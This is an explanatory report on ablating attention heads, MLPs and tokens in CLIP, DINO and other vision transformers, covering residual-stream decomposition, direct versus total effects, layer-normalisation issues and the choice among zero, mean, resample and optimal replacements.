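# Ablating heads and layers in CLIP and self-supervised vision transformers

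## What are these models made of, and what does ablating a part mean?

A vision transformer is a neural network that converts an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, which other software can use to name the main object, find similar pictures or match the picture with a caption. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the design from language processing with as few changes as possible. CLIP and DINO, two well-known families of image encoders, build on this architecture. Ablating a part of such a network means switching it off in the trained model, or replacing it with something neutral, and then measuring what the model can no longer do. Researchers do this to find out which parts carry which content, such as an object's class, its location or text in the scene.

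### One image, from pixels to vector

A ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It cuts a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's token. (The two numbers are equal only by coincidence at this patch size.) The model places one more token, the class token, before the patch tokens. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image. The model then adds a learned position vector to each token, which keeps information about where each patch was in the photograph.

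The 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block has two sublayers, an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network). Neither sublayer overwrites the token vectors. It computes an update and adds it. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens that enter block $\ell$, the equations that Dosovitskiy and colleagues give are

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

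$$z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, and LN for layer normalisation, which brings each token vector to a standard scale before the sublayer uses it. The last term in each line matters most for ablation because it carries the old state forward unchanged. Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Its final value is the starting vector plus 24 updates, one from each sublayer. After the last block, the model normalises the class token's state once more and uses the result as the representation of the image.

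Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. In a ViT-B each attention sublayer contains 12 heads, which work in parallel. From every token a head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers, known as the query, the key and the value. The match between one token's query and another token's key fixes how strongly the second token contributes to the first:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(q k^\top / \sqrt{64}\right)$$

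The softmax makes the weights for each token positive and makes them sum to one, so the head's output at any position is a weighted average of the values at all positions. The sublayer joins the 12 outputs and multiplies them by a learned matrix to get back to 768 numbers. This multiplication is linear, so the whole update equals a sum of 12 vectors, one per head, which is why one can remove a single head. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) rely on this property in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. The MLP processes each token separately. It widens the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it to 768 again.

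A ViT-B, with 12 blocks of 12 heads, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A ViT-Large, with 24 blocks of 16 heads, has 384 heads. The largest DINOv2 model has 960 and the largest DINOv3 model has 1,280. One head is a much larger share of a network with 144 heads than of one with 1,280, which matters when comparing studies that report the effect of losing "a head". In this report, a "component" is any part of the network that one can ablate, from a single head to a whole block, including attention sublayers and MLPs.

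### How the models learn, and how one gets an answer out of them

The models in the ablation literature share this architecture, apart from details such as how they encode position. They differ far more in their training, which also determines what readout a model needs to turn its representation into an answer.

DeiT is the simplest case. According to *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), DeiT-B is identical to ViT-B, with training better suited to a shortage of data. The original vision transformer did best after training on a private collection of 300 million labelled images. DeiT makes do with ImageNet-1K, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and heavy data augmentation. The training penalises wrong class labels, and the classifier on top of the representation learns together with everything below it, so DeiT comes with its readout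 built in. (Some DeiT models carry an additional token for learning from a second network. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, who removed layers from DeiT-Base, chose a version trained without this distillation.)

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and used them to train CLIP's two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Each training step compares every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the mismatched ones. The comparison requires image and text vectors to be in the same space, so a learned matrix maps the vision transformer's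 final class-token state into the space of the text vectors.

This shared space lets CLIP classify images without any labelled training images, which is called zero-shot classification. To classify an image, one puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Using the photo template instead of bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and combining 80 templates added another 3.5. A zero-shot score thus depends partly on choices unrelated to the image encoder. Much of the ablation work on CLIP, including that of Gandelsman and colleagues, uses OpenCLIP, a family of open replications trained on public data.

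DINO had neither captions nor labels. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained it by self-distillation, in which a network learns to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. The procedure cuts several crops from an image, two large and the rest small. The student network processes all of them and the teacher only the large ones. Each network ends in a temporary head that converts the class token into a probability distribution, and the student minimises the cross-entropy

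$$-\sum p_t \log p_s$$

between the teacher's distribution $p_t$ for one crop and its own distribution $p_s$ for another. A small crop of a dog's ear must therefore lead to the same output as a view of most of the dog. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Left alone, the pair could satisfy the objective by giving one constant output for every image, and Caron and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's output and sharpening what remains. The class token keeps its name in DINO although no class label ever touches it.

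In DINO only the class token has a training target. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) adds one for the patch tokens. The student receives an image with some patches masked and has to match the teacher's output at the masked positions. *DINOv2* also adds a loss term, KoLeo, that spreads the vectors of a batch apart, and moves from ImageNet to 142 million automatically selected images. In the released family, only the largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, was trained from scratch, and the smaller ones were trained to imitate it.

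Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the recipe to 6.7 billion parameters and met an awkward problem. As training went on, classification from the class token kept improving, while segmentation from the patch tokens declined after roughly 200,000 steps. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, penalises the distance

$$\left\| X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\|_F^2$$

where the rows of $X_S$ are the student's normalised patch vectors and those of $X_G$ come from an earlier checkpoint. The patch vectors may change as long as their similarities to one another stay close to what they were. DINOv3 also has four registers, extra learned tokens that stand for no patch and give the model a place for global computation; DINOv2 exists with and without them. Here too the small, base and large models are students of the biggest one, and these are the sizes that ablation studies of DINOv3 tend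 to use. Such a study examines a distilled network, and its findings need not carry over to the teacher.

This training doesn't give any of the DINO models a way to name what is in an image, so labels have to come from elsewhere. The usual method is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the model's representations while the model itself stays frozen. The alternative is a nearest-neighbour vote, which stores the representations of many labelled images, finds those closest to the new image (Caron and colleagues settled on 20) and takes the majority class. Siméoni and colleagues later trained a text encoder to fit the frozen DINOv3, with two additional transformer layers on top of the vision model. That combination can classify zero-shot, but the backbone was trained without these additions.

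### Four measures of what a model can do

Zero-shot accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class's sentence has the highest similarity. Linear-probe accuracy is the share that a trained probe classifies correctly. The two can differ widely for the same representation. Radford and colleagues report 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for their best CLIP model, while Oquab and colleagues fitted a linear probe to it and got 85.3%. So the representation holds class information that the text-derived classifier does not use. If zero-shot accuracy falls after an ablation, the class information may be gone, or it may remain in a form that no longer aligns with the text vectors.

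Retrieval recall measures how often a model finds a correct match when it ranks a collection by similarity to a query. Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the top result is correct, while Recall@5 and Recall@10 count a correct match anywhere in the top five or ten. With CLIP, the query can be a caption and the collection images, or the reverse. Models without text can search only from image to image. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, test retrieval with 2,000 ImageNet pictures and altered views of them, and a small intact DINOv2 scores 99.7%. This task is too easy to reveal moderate damage, and it is closer to recognising a particular picture than to identifying what kind of thing the picture shows.

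Segmentation means assigning a class to every region of an image. Its standard score is mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area shared by the prediction and the ground truth by the total area covered by either, then averages over classes. A perfect score is 100%. To test a frozen model, researchers train a linear layer on the patch tokens, so mIoU depends on local information that the class token need not contain. On the ADE20k benchmark, Siméoni and colleagues report 55.9 for DINOv3 and 42.7 for SigLIP 2, a recent encoder with CLIP-style training. During training, they had to correct a decline in segmentation that occurred while classification improved, which is good evidence that one score cannot substitute for the other.

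### Ablation

Finding out whether a model's final answer depends on a head requires intervening on that head, because an attention map from the intact model shows only where the head gets its values. For example, Caron and colleagues published maps of the attention from DINO's class token in the last block, in which individual heads trace the outline of the main object.

Ablation is that interference. The experimenter takes a trained model, leaves all its weights as they are, replaces the output of a component $c$ with some substitute $r$ while the model processes a set of images, and compares the scores:

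$$\Delta = \text{score(intact model)} - \text{score(model with } c \text{ replaced by } r)$$

Machine-learning papers also use "ablation" in a different sense. In an "ablation study", researchers remove a design choice, retrain the model without it and measure how much worse it performs. When Oquab and colleagues removed DINOv2's masked-patch objective, segmentation on ADE20k fell from 47.1 to 44.2 mIoU, while linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%. This is evidence about the effect of the objective, but not about where in the network the patch-level content sits. The retrained model is a different network that could organize itself differently throughout training, whereas a model that loses a head after training cannot adapt in this way.

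Ablation more closely resembles the lesion study in neuroscience, which infers what a piece of brain tissue does from the deficits that follow damage to it. The known weakness of lesion studies, as Parodi and colleagues note, is that damage cascades through connected circuits, so the deficits overstate how much of the function the injured tissue performed.

An ablation study must choose which component to remove, what to put in its place, and what to measure. Gandelsman and colleagues replace the output of each attention sublayer or MLP they ablate in CLIP with its average over the ImageNet validation images, then measure zero-shot accuracy. Viespoli and Nanni delete attention sublayers, MLPs or entire blocks. Deleting part of a residual network is the same as setting the update it adds to zero, because the existing state still passes through. Parodi and colleagues ablate tokens instead of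 components. They overwrite the class token or the registers after every block with zeros or more natural values, then measure performance on classification, retrieval and segmentation.

Measuring the effect of an ablation involves two decisions that are easy to overlook. The first is whether to let later components react to the change, which gives the total effect, or to count only the removed component's own addition to the final representation, which gives the direct effect. The second is whether to keep the classifier fitted to the intact model or fit a new one. Keeping the old classifier tests whether it still works on the damaged representation, while fitting a new one tests whether the information is still recoverable. Viespoli and Nanni do both, and find that a new linear classifier on the frozen, shortened network often recovers accuracy that the old one had lost. Some of the information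 that seems missing in the first test is therefore still present, but in a form the old classifier could not use.

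## How can one component's contribution be separated from the rest?

The class token's final state is a sum of updates, so recording those updates shows what each component added directly. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for CLIP. Their method does not capture indirect effects, because an early head that adds almost nothing to the final state may still supply most of a later head's input. Separating one component's contribution from the rest therefore requires measuring both what it adds directly and how it affects the final state through later components.

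### From the image vector to single heads and tokens

Let $z_{\ell,i}$ be the state of token $i$ after block $\ell$, with $i=0$ for the class token. CLIP's image vector is $M(I) = P z_{L,0}$, where $L$ is the number of blocks and $P$ is the learned matrix that maps into the space of the text vectors. (The final layer normalisation comes in below.) Write $u_\ell$ for the update that the attention sublayer of block $\ell$ adds at the class token, and $m_\ell$ for the MLP's update there. The two residual equations of a block then combine into one:

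$$z_{\ell,0} = z_{\ell-1,0} + u_\ell + m_\ell$$

The same equation holds for the block before, so one can substitute it for $z_{\ell-1,0}$, and go on substituting until only the starting vector is left. Because $P$ is linear, it applies to each term separately:

$$M(I) = P z_{0,0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P u_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P m_\ell$$

For a ViT-B/16, this is a sum of 25 vectors. The first is the same for every image, and the other 24, one for each sublayer, vary.

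The sum includes only updates to the class token. The MLP in block 5 also changes the 196 patch tokens, and a head in block 10 may later carry the result to the class token, but the sum counts this as the head's contribution, not the MLP's.

The attention terms split further, by head and by token:

$$u_\ell = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1,i})$$

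Here $H$ is the number of heads, $N$ the number of patches, and $\alpha_i^{\ell,h}$ the attention weight from the class token to token $i$. The matrix $W_{VO}^{\ell,h}$ combines the head's value map with its slice of the sublayer's output matrix. Multiplying one of these summands by $P$ gives $c_{i,\ell,h}$, the contribution of one token through one head. A ViT-B/16 has 144 × 197 = 28,368 of these contributions for each image.

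Summing the terms over positions $i$ gives a head's contribution, and summing them over layers $\ell$ and heads $h$ gives a position's contribution. Each sum is a vector in CLIP's shared space, so its inner product with the text vector for "a photo of a dog" measures how much that head or position adds to the dog score. Gandelsman and colleagues use the same property to label heads with text.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) point out in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* that the token in such a term belongs to the component's input, not to the original image. By block 11, for example, ten attention sublayers have mixed information from other positions into the token in the top left corner. A map of these contributions therefore shows which token positions a head took information from, but that information may have come from elsewhere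 in the image.

### What happens to layer normalisation

Between the last block and the matrix $P$, most implementations of CLIP normalise the class token's state. With $x$ for that state, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of its numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for learned vectors and $\epsilon$ for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the operation is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \underbrace{\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}}_{A} * x \;-\; \underbrace{\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} - \beta\right)}_{B}$$

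where $*$ multiplies the vectors number by number. This looks linear but is not, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on $x$. Gandelsman and colleagues take both values from the intact model's forward pass on each image and from then on treat them as constants. They absorb $A$ into $P$ and divide the remaining constant equally among the terms $c_{i,\ell,h}$. The terms then still add up to the intact image vector.

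The assumption matters only when one removes a term. In a real network, the removal would change $x$, and therefore $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but the decomposition keeps their old values. Only $\sigma$ causes a problem, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and one could assign each component its own part of $\mu$. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model whose normalisation rescales without subtracting a mean. They fixed the scale at its value from the forward pass, which makes every layer's effect on the output scores linear.

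*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes an effect that freezing the normalisation scale hides. When an ablation shrinks the summed vector, normalisation amplifies all the remaining contributions and makes up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) puts this compensation at around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, with each measurement capped between 0 and 100%. The same paper examines a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, where only the final normalisation could react to an ablation. Setting this head's output to zero sometimes increased the model's preference for an answer that the head had supported.

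This should affect CLIP's zero-shot accuracy less. A change in $\sigma$ multiplies all contributions by the same factor, and cosine similarity ignores the image vector's length. The change can therefore reorder the classes only through the learned constant $\beta$, which is not rescaled. This argument does not apply to scores that depend on the size of a margin.

The normalisations inside the blocks need no correction in the sum, because the decomposition uses each sublayer's output as it stands. But removing a component while the model runs changes the input that every later sublayer normalises. One can test for this effect by replaying recorded normalisation values. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, another language model, while searching for backup heads, whose contribution grows when certain other heads are absent. The score for telling backup heads from the rest,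 where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.941 to 0.983 with the scale frozen, and to 0.978 with both scale and mean frozen. Normalisation had therefore made the backup signal in that model harder to detect, but had not created it.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose the final vector is $c + R(c)$, where $c$ is what the component adds itself and $R(c)$ is everything else, including later components that respond to $c$. Depending on where an ablation puts the substitute $r$ in place of $c$, it removes one of three effects:

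$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct effect} &= [c + R(c)] - [r + R(c)] \\
\text{indirect effect} &= [c + R(c)] - [c + R(r)] \\
\text{total effect} &= [c + R(c)] - [r + R(r)]
\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is the sum of the other two, $(c-r)$ and $R(c)-R(r)$. This also holds for any score that is linear in the final vector, such as the margin between two classes when the scale is frozen. It doesn't hold for accuracy, which changes only when a different class has the highest score.

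*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, describes how to remove a head's direct, total or indirect effect. Removing the direct effect means running the model unchanged, then subtracting the head's output at the very end and adding a substitute. Removing the total effect means making the replacement during the run, so that it affects everything downstream. Removing only the indirect effect means making the replacement during the run, then taking the substitute out at the end and putting the original output back.

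The difference appears even in a network with two components and two classes. Component $a$ outputs (1,0). Component $b$ comes later and outputs (2,1) when its input includes $a$'s output, but (0,1) when $a$'s output is replaced by its mean, (0,0). The network adds the outputs of $a$ and $b$, and the two numbers in the sum are the scores of class 1 and class 2.

| Removed | Output of $a$ in the sum | Output of $b$ | Sum | Margin of class 1 |
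|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1,0) | (2,1) | (3,1) | 2 |
| direct effect of $a$ | (0,0) | (2,1) | (2,1) | 1 |
| influence of $a$ on $b$ | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | 0 |
| both | (0,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) | −1 |

The direct effect of $a$ on the margin is 1, its indirect effect is 2 and its total effect is 3. If class 1 is correct, removing the direct effect leaves the answer correct, but removing both effects makes it wrong. If we measured only direct effects and counted correct answers, we would find that $a$ makes no difference to the answer for this image.

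The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. If $b$ instead outputs (3,1) when $a$ is missing, removing $a$ from the running model leaves the sum at (3,1) and the margin at 2. The total effect is then zero, although the direct effect is still 1. The indirect effect is −1 because $b$ fully compensates for the loss of $a$.

McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation, though usually partial, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a certain athlete plays, and measured each layer's direct and total effects on the score of the model's preferred answer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also break the layers that depend on it.

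To find the cause, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the direct effects of all the layers again. When they replaced attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off, so training with missing units cannot explain these changes. The experiment is a good template for vision models too, because the ablation causes other layers to compensate and the direct effects show which layers do so.

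### Second-order effects

An indirect effect combines every route through the later network, but one can also follow a single kind of route. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) does this for neurons, the intermediate numbers inside each MLP. The direct effect of these neurons is negligible. Removing a single neuron from the running model also reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others compensate.

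The second-order effect is what a neuron sends through the later attention heads, one head at a time, and from there straight to the output. Take neuron $n$ in block $\ell$, with activation $p_i$ at token $i$. It adds $p_i w$ to that token, where $w$ is a fixed column of the MLP's output matrix. A later head multiplies this by its attention weight for the token and by its matrix $W_{VO}$, and $P$ maps the result into the shared space. Adding up all later blocks, heads and tokens gives

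$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{\ell'=\ell+1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\left(p_i(I)\,\alpha_i^{\ell',h}(I)\right)\left(P\,W_{VO}^{\ell',h}\,w\right)$$

The left bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the right bracket is a direction in CLIP's shared space that depends only on the model's weights. Layer normalisation complicates this slightly because the normalisations before the later head and before $P$ each contribute a scale and a constant. The paper incorporates these as it does in the direct decomposition.

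The formula uses the attention weights of the intact model, so the second-order effect leaves out the changes a neuron can make to those weights through the queries and keys of later heads. It also leaves out routes through later MLPs and routes through two or more heads. In the two-component example, suppose $b$ is a head that gives weight 0.5 to the token carrying the output of $a$, and its matrix doubles its input from that token. Then $a$ reaches the output through $b$ as 0.5 × 2 × (1,0) = (1,0), a second-order effect of 1 on the margin. The full indirect effect was 2, and the other 1 arises because $a$ also changes how $b$ distributes its attention.

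Terminology varies between papers, so comparing them takes some caution. In the neuron paper, Gandelsman and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the whole change in the output after an intervention on a neuron, which is the total effect as defined above. They found that ablating this effect for all neurons of a layer at once reduced accuracy less than ablating the second-order effects did, and they attribute the difference to self-repair.

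### Models that are not plain stacks of blocks

The derivation for CLIP relies on a class token that runs through the whole network and that each layer only adds to. Swin and MaxViT, two vision transformers trained with class labels, do not fit this pattern. Swin computes attention within small windows and shifts the windows from one layer to the next. MaxViT alternates between attention inside blocks of neighbouring positions and attention over a sparse grid, and also has convolutional blocks. Such networks may also pool, downsample or merge patches between attention layers. An early head's output therefore passes through several more operations before it reaches the network's output, and the head's contribution is what remains at the end. The final representation may also be an average over all tokens instead of one token's state.

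One could work out the algebra afresh for each architecture. Balasubramanian and colleagues automated it with an algorithm called RepDecompose. When a model processes an image, deep-learning software can keep a computation graph, a record of which operation produced each array of numbers from which inputs. RepDecompose starts at the final representation and walks this graph backwards. What it does at each step depends on the operation it meets:

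- At an addition, such as a residual connection, it follows both branches and keeps their contributions apart.
- At a linear map, it decomposes the input first and then applies the map to every piece. It divides any constant that the map adds equally among the pieces.
- At an operation that sums over tokens or joins the heads, it leaves out the summing and returns the summands.
- At a non-linear operation it stops and returns the array whole.

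After every step the pieces still add up to the array that the algorithm has just decomposed.

In a plain block, the walk first reaches a layer normalisation, which RepDecompose treats as linear by using the recorded mean and scale. It then reaches the addition of the MLP's update. Along the MLP branch, it passes through the output matrix and stops at the non-linear activation function, so the MLP is treated as a single contribution. Along the other branch, it reaches the attention update, passes through the output matrix and separates the heads. Each head multiplies attention weights by values. The weights come from a softmax, which is non-linear, so the walk treats them as fixed and separates the values by token.

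The algorithm could continue from the values into earlier blocks, but its terms would then describe one component acting through another. Balasubramanian and colleagues prevent this by cutting the graph at each component's input, so the algorithm returns only direct contributions. It still follows the residual branch, which leads to the earlier components' own direct contributions.

They also limit how finely they divide the network, because the number of possible pieces grows very fast. The pieces are attention heads and MLPs, while convolutional blocks stay undivided. For DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, they analyse the components of the last ten sublayers separately and combine everything earlier into one remainder. Those ten sublayers contain 65 components (5 × 12 heads plus 5 MLPs). Swin has 134 components in its last 12 layers, and MaxViT 156 in its last 20.

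A decomposition needs a separate readout. The pieces of a DINO representation require a trained probe, and describing them in words requires an additional learned map to CLIP. In the convolutional versions of CLIP, image representations already share a space with text. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) extends the decomposition to these models, with one term for each pair of a neuron and an attention head.

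### What each effect can establish, and what it costs

A direct effect measures only how much a component's own output changes the score under a given readout. It is good evidence about where the final vector gets its content but poor evidence about where the model computed that content, since a late head may only relay what earlier MLPs computed at the patch tokens. The model may still need a component whose direct effect is zero. The direct effects in CLIP come mostly from the last few attention layers, but those layers depend on what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

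Direct effects take little compute to measure, because one forward pass per image yields all contributions, and every further ablation only requires subtracting and adding stored vectors. The limiting factor is storage. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, with 384 heads and 768 numbers per contribution, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images need about 59 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing all 257 tokens separately would raise this to about 15 terabytes, so it makes sense to compute token maps only for the images of interest. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran most of their experiments, including training the maps to CLIP, on a single RTX A5000 graphics card.

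A total effect measures how the score changes when the model runs without the component's normal output. A large total effect shows that later computation or the readout depended on that output, but it doesn't show that the component itself carried the content in question. A small total effect may mean that the component is idle or that other components compensated.

Each total effect requires its own run. Testing the 144 heads of a ViT-B individually takes 144 ablated passes per image in addition to the intact one, and testing all pairs takes 10,296. Starting each run at the ablated component saves some computation, because the activations before it don't change. The indirect effect takes as much computation as the total effect, plus a subtraction. It isolates the part of a component's effect that passes through other components, but compensation and dependence contribute to it with opposite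 signs and can cancel.

How researchers describe a component can depend on which of these effects they measure. Gould and colleagues studied a "successor head", an attention head that continues sequences, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday", in the language model Pythia-1.4B. They collected the cases where ablating the head made the model's predictions worse and measured how much of the added error came from sequences. The share was 38% for the direct effect, 27% for the total effect and 6.5% for the indirect effect. The head's effect on sequence predictions evidently reaches the output mostly without passing through later components, and researchers who measured only the indirect effect would probably not have called it a successor head.

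Second-order effects show what neurons pass on through attention, which neither direct nor total effects show well. They don't measure how a neuron redirects attention. Computing them requires no training, but it involves combining many neurons with many later heads. The longest experiment in Gandelsman and colleagues' neuron paper ablated the second-order effects of a ViT-L/14 layer by layer. It took five days on one A100 graphics card, even though they evaluated that model on only a tenth of the ImageNet validation images.

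With the scale frozen, a direct effect is proportional to the size of the change, so moving a component's output half as far towards the substitute has half the effect on the margin. A total effect need not be proportional, because later components can respond weakly to a small change and strongly to a large one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) therefore treats the size of the intervention as a dose and measures how the total effect varies with it. Setting an output to zero and setting it to its average over a dataset are then different doses, and they can give different total effects for the same component.

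## What should replace a removed component?

A hypothetical model sorts photographs into cats and dogs by a single number. One head outputs 10 on every image. The other components together add 1 for a cat and subtract 1 for a dog, and the model predicts "cat" when the sum is above 10. Cats get 11 and dogs get 9, so the intact model is always right. Replacing the head's output with its mean, which is also 10, changes nothing. Replacing it with zero leaves 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Both sums are below 10, so the model classifies every image as a dog, and accuracy on a balanced test set falls from 100% to 50%, even though the head carried no information about the image.

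Zero-ablation causes the error in this example by removing a constant that the readout's threshold took into account. Cascading damage can't explain the error, because no later component reacts. Someone who saw only the zero-ablation result might wrongly conclude that the head recognises cats. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits this objection to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and illustrates it with a head that always adds 100 to the residual stream. In the paper's small model, mean-ablation of first-layer heads raised the squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their outputs hardly depended on the input.

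### Five replacements

Write $c(I)$ for a component's output on image $I$, and $\mu$ for the average of that output over a reference set of images. The output then splits into a constant and a deviation particular to the image, $c(I) = \mu + \delta(I)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, uses this split to compare zero-ablation with mean-ablation, and it helps with the other replacements too. The substitute $r$ can be

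$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & r = 0\\
\text{mean:}\quad & r = \mu\\
\text{matched noise:}\quad & r = \mu + s * \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\\
\text{resample:}\quad & r = c(I')\\
\text{optimal:}\quad & r = a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_I\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(I; a),\, M(I)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s$ contains the standard deviation of each number in the output, $I'$ is an image drawn independently of $I$, and $M(I;a)$ is the model's answer to image $I$ when the component outputs $a$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the ablated model's answers differ from the intact model's.

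None of the five substitutes depends on the image the model is processing, so each destroys all the information about the image in the component's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call any such replacement a total ablation. The methods differ only in what they leave or put in place of that information.

Zero-ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, removing even the constant $\mu$. It needs no data, which partly explains its popularity. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), Michel and colleagues introduced it for heads in 2019, when they tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed very little.

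Mean-ablation removes $\delta(I)$ and keeps $\mu$. Matched noise also keeps the usual amount of variation in each dimension, but it destroys the correlations between dimensions. (Some studies add noise to the original output instead of replacing it, which is only a partial ablation because some of the original information survives.) Resample ablation also preserves the correlations, because it substitutes an output that the component really produced, but that output contains information about the wrong image.

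Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that increases the loss least. They search for this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. For a head, they optimize the constant before the output matrix, so that it cannot contribute in directions the head never uses. No total ablation can produce a smaller expected loss than the optimal constant. A random substitute that is independent of the image is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of those constants' losses, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

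### Deleting information and inserting it

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can damage performance by deleting information that the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed model may treat the image as a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that no training image produced.

The difference appears if the head instead outputs 12 for cats and 8 for dogs, while the other components still add or subtract 1. The accuracies below are for equal numbers of cats and dogs.

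| Replacement | Head always outputs 10 | Head outputs 12 for cats, 8 for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| zero | 50% | 50% |
| mean | 100% | 100% |
| matched noise | 100% | 69% |
| resample | 100% | 50% |
| optimal | 100% | 100% |

The second head carries information, but the other components carry enough for a correct answer without it. Mean-ablation and optimal ablation therefore leave accuracy intact, though the distance from the threshold shrinks from 3 to 1, so a finer metric than accuracy would show the loss. Under resample ablation, half of the cats receive a dog's output of 8 and end at 9, below the threshold. The model misclassifies them because the head's output now favors the wrong answer and outweighs the other components. A large resample effect thus shows that the head's output influences the model's answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model could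 answer correctly without the head.

The usual objection to zero-ablation is that it pushes later components off distribution by giving them inputs unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that this can make an irrelevant component look relevant, because removing it disturbs later components that do matter. In its experiments on language models, zero-ablation was so aggressive that the researchers had to keep more components to maintain good performance.

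Li and Janson consider the term "off distribution" too loose for the inside of a network. One can usually predict a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement, including an output's mean or a real output from another image, creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally. The harm depends on how later components respond to the mismatch.

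The mean can also be a value that the component never outputs. For example, a head that outputs 10 for pictures with writing and −10 for all others has a mean of 0 on a set where half the pictures contain writing. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant replacement when the rest of the computation is linear in the component's output and the loss is the squared error. Direct effects with a frozen normalisation scale nearly meet this condition, but total effects generally don't.

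Li and Janson compared replacements by ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small, which has as many of each as a ViT-B. The model had to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something. The average loss was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with means and only 0.0035 with optimal constants. For the median component, the optimal loss was 11% of the zero-ablation loss and 33% of the mean-ablation loss. If the optimal loss is a fair estimate of deletion, about two thirds of the mean-ablation loss for a typical component was due to spoofing.

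The ranking of the components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the component's output from a copy of the sentence with different names and so changes little besides the information being studied. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero-ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. A researcher who uses zero-ablation to pick the ten most important heads may pick the wrong ones. These figures come from a language model on one narrow task, where the sentences are so similar that a single well-chosen constant can suit nearly all of them. A constant that has to suit all thousand ImageNet classes may work less well.

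Replacing a component with zeros can still make sense when testing whether a model can do without it entirely. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zeros for this reason, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. This is a narrower claim than that the heads carry the content in question.

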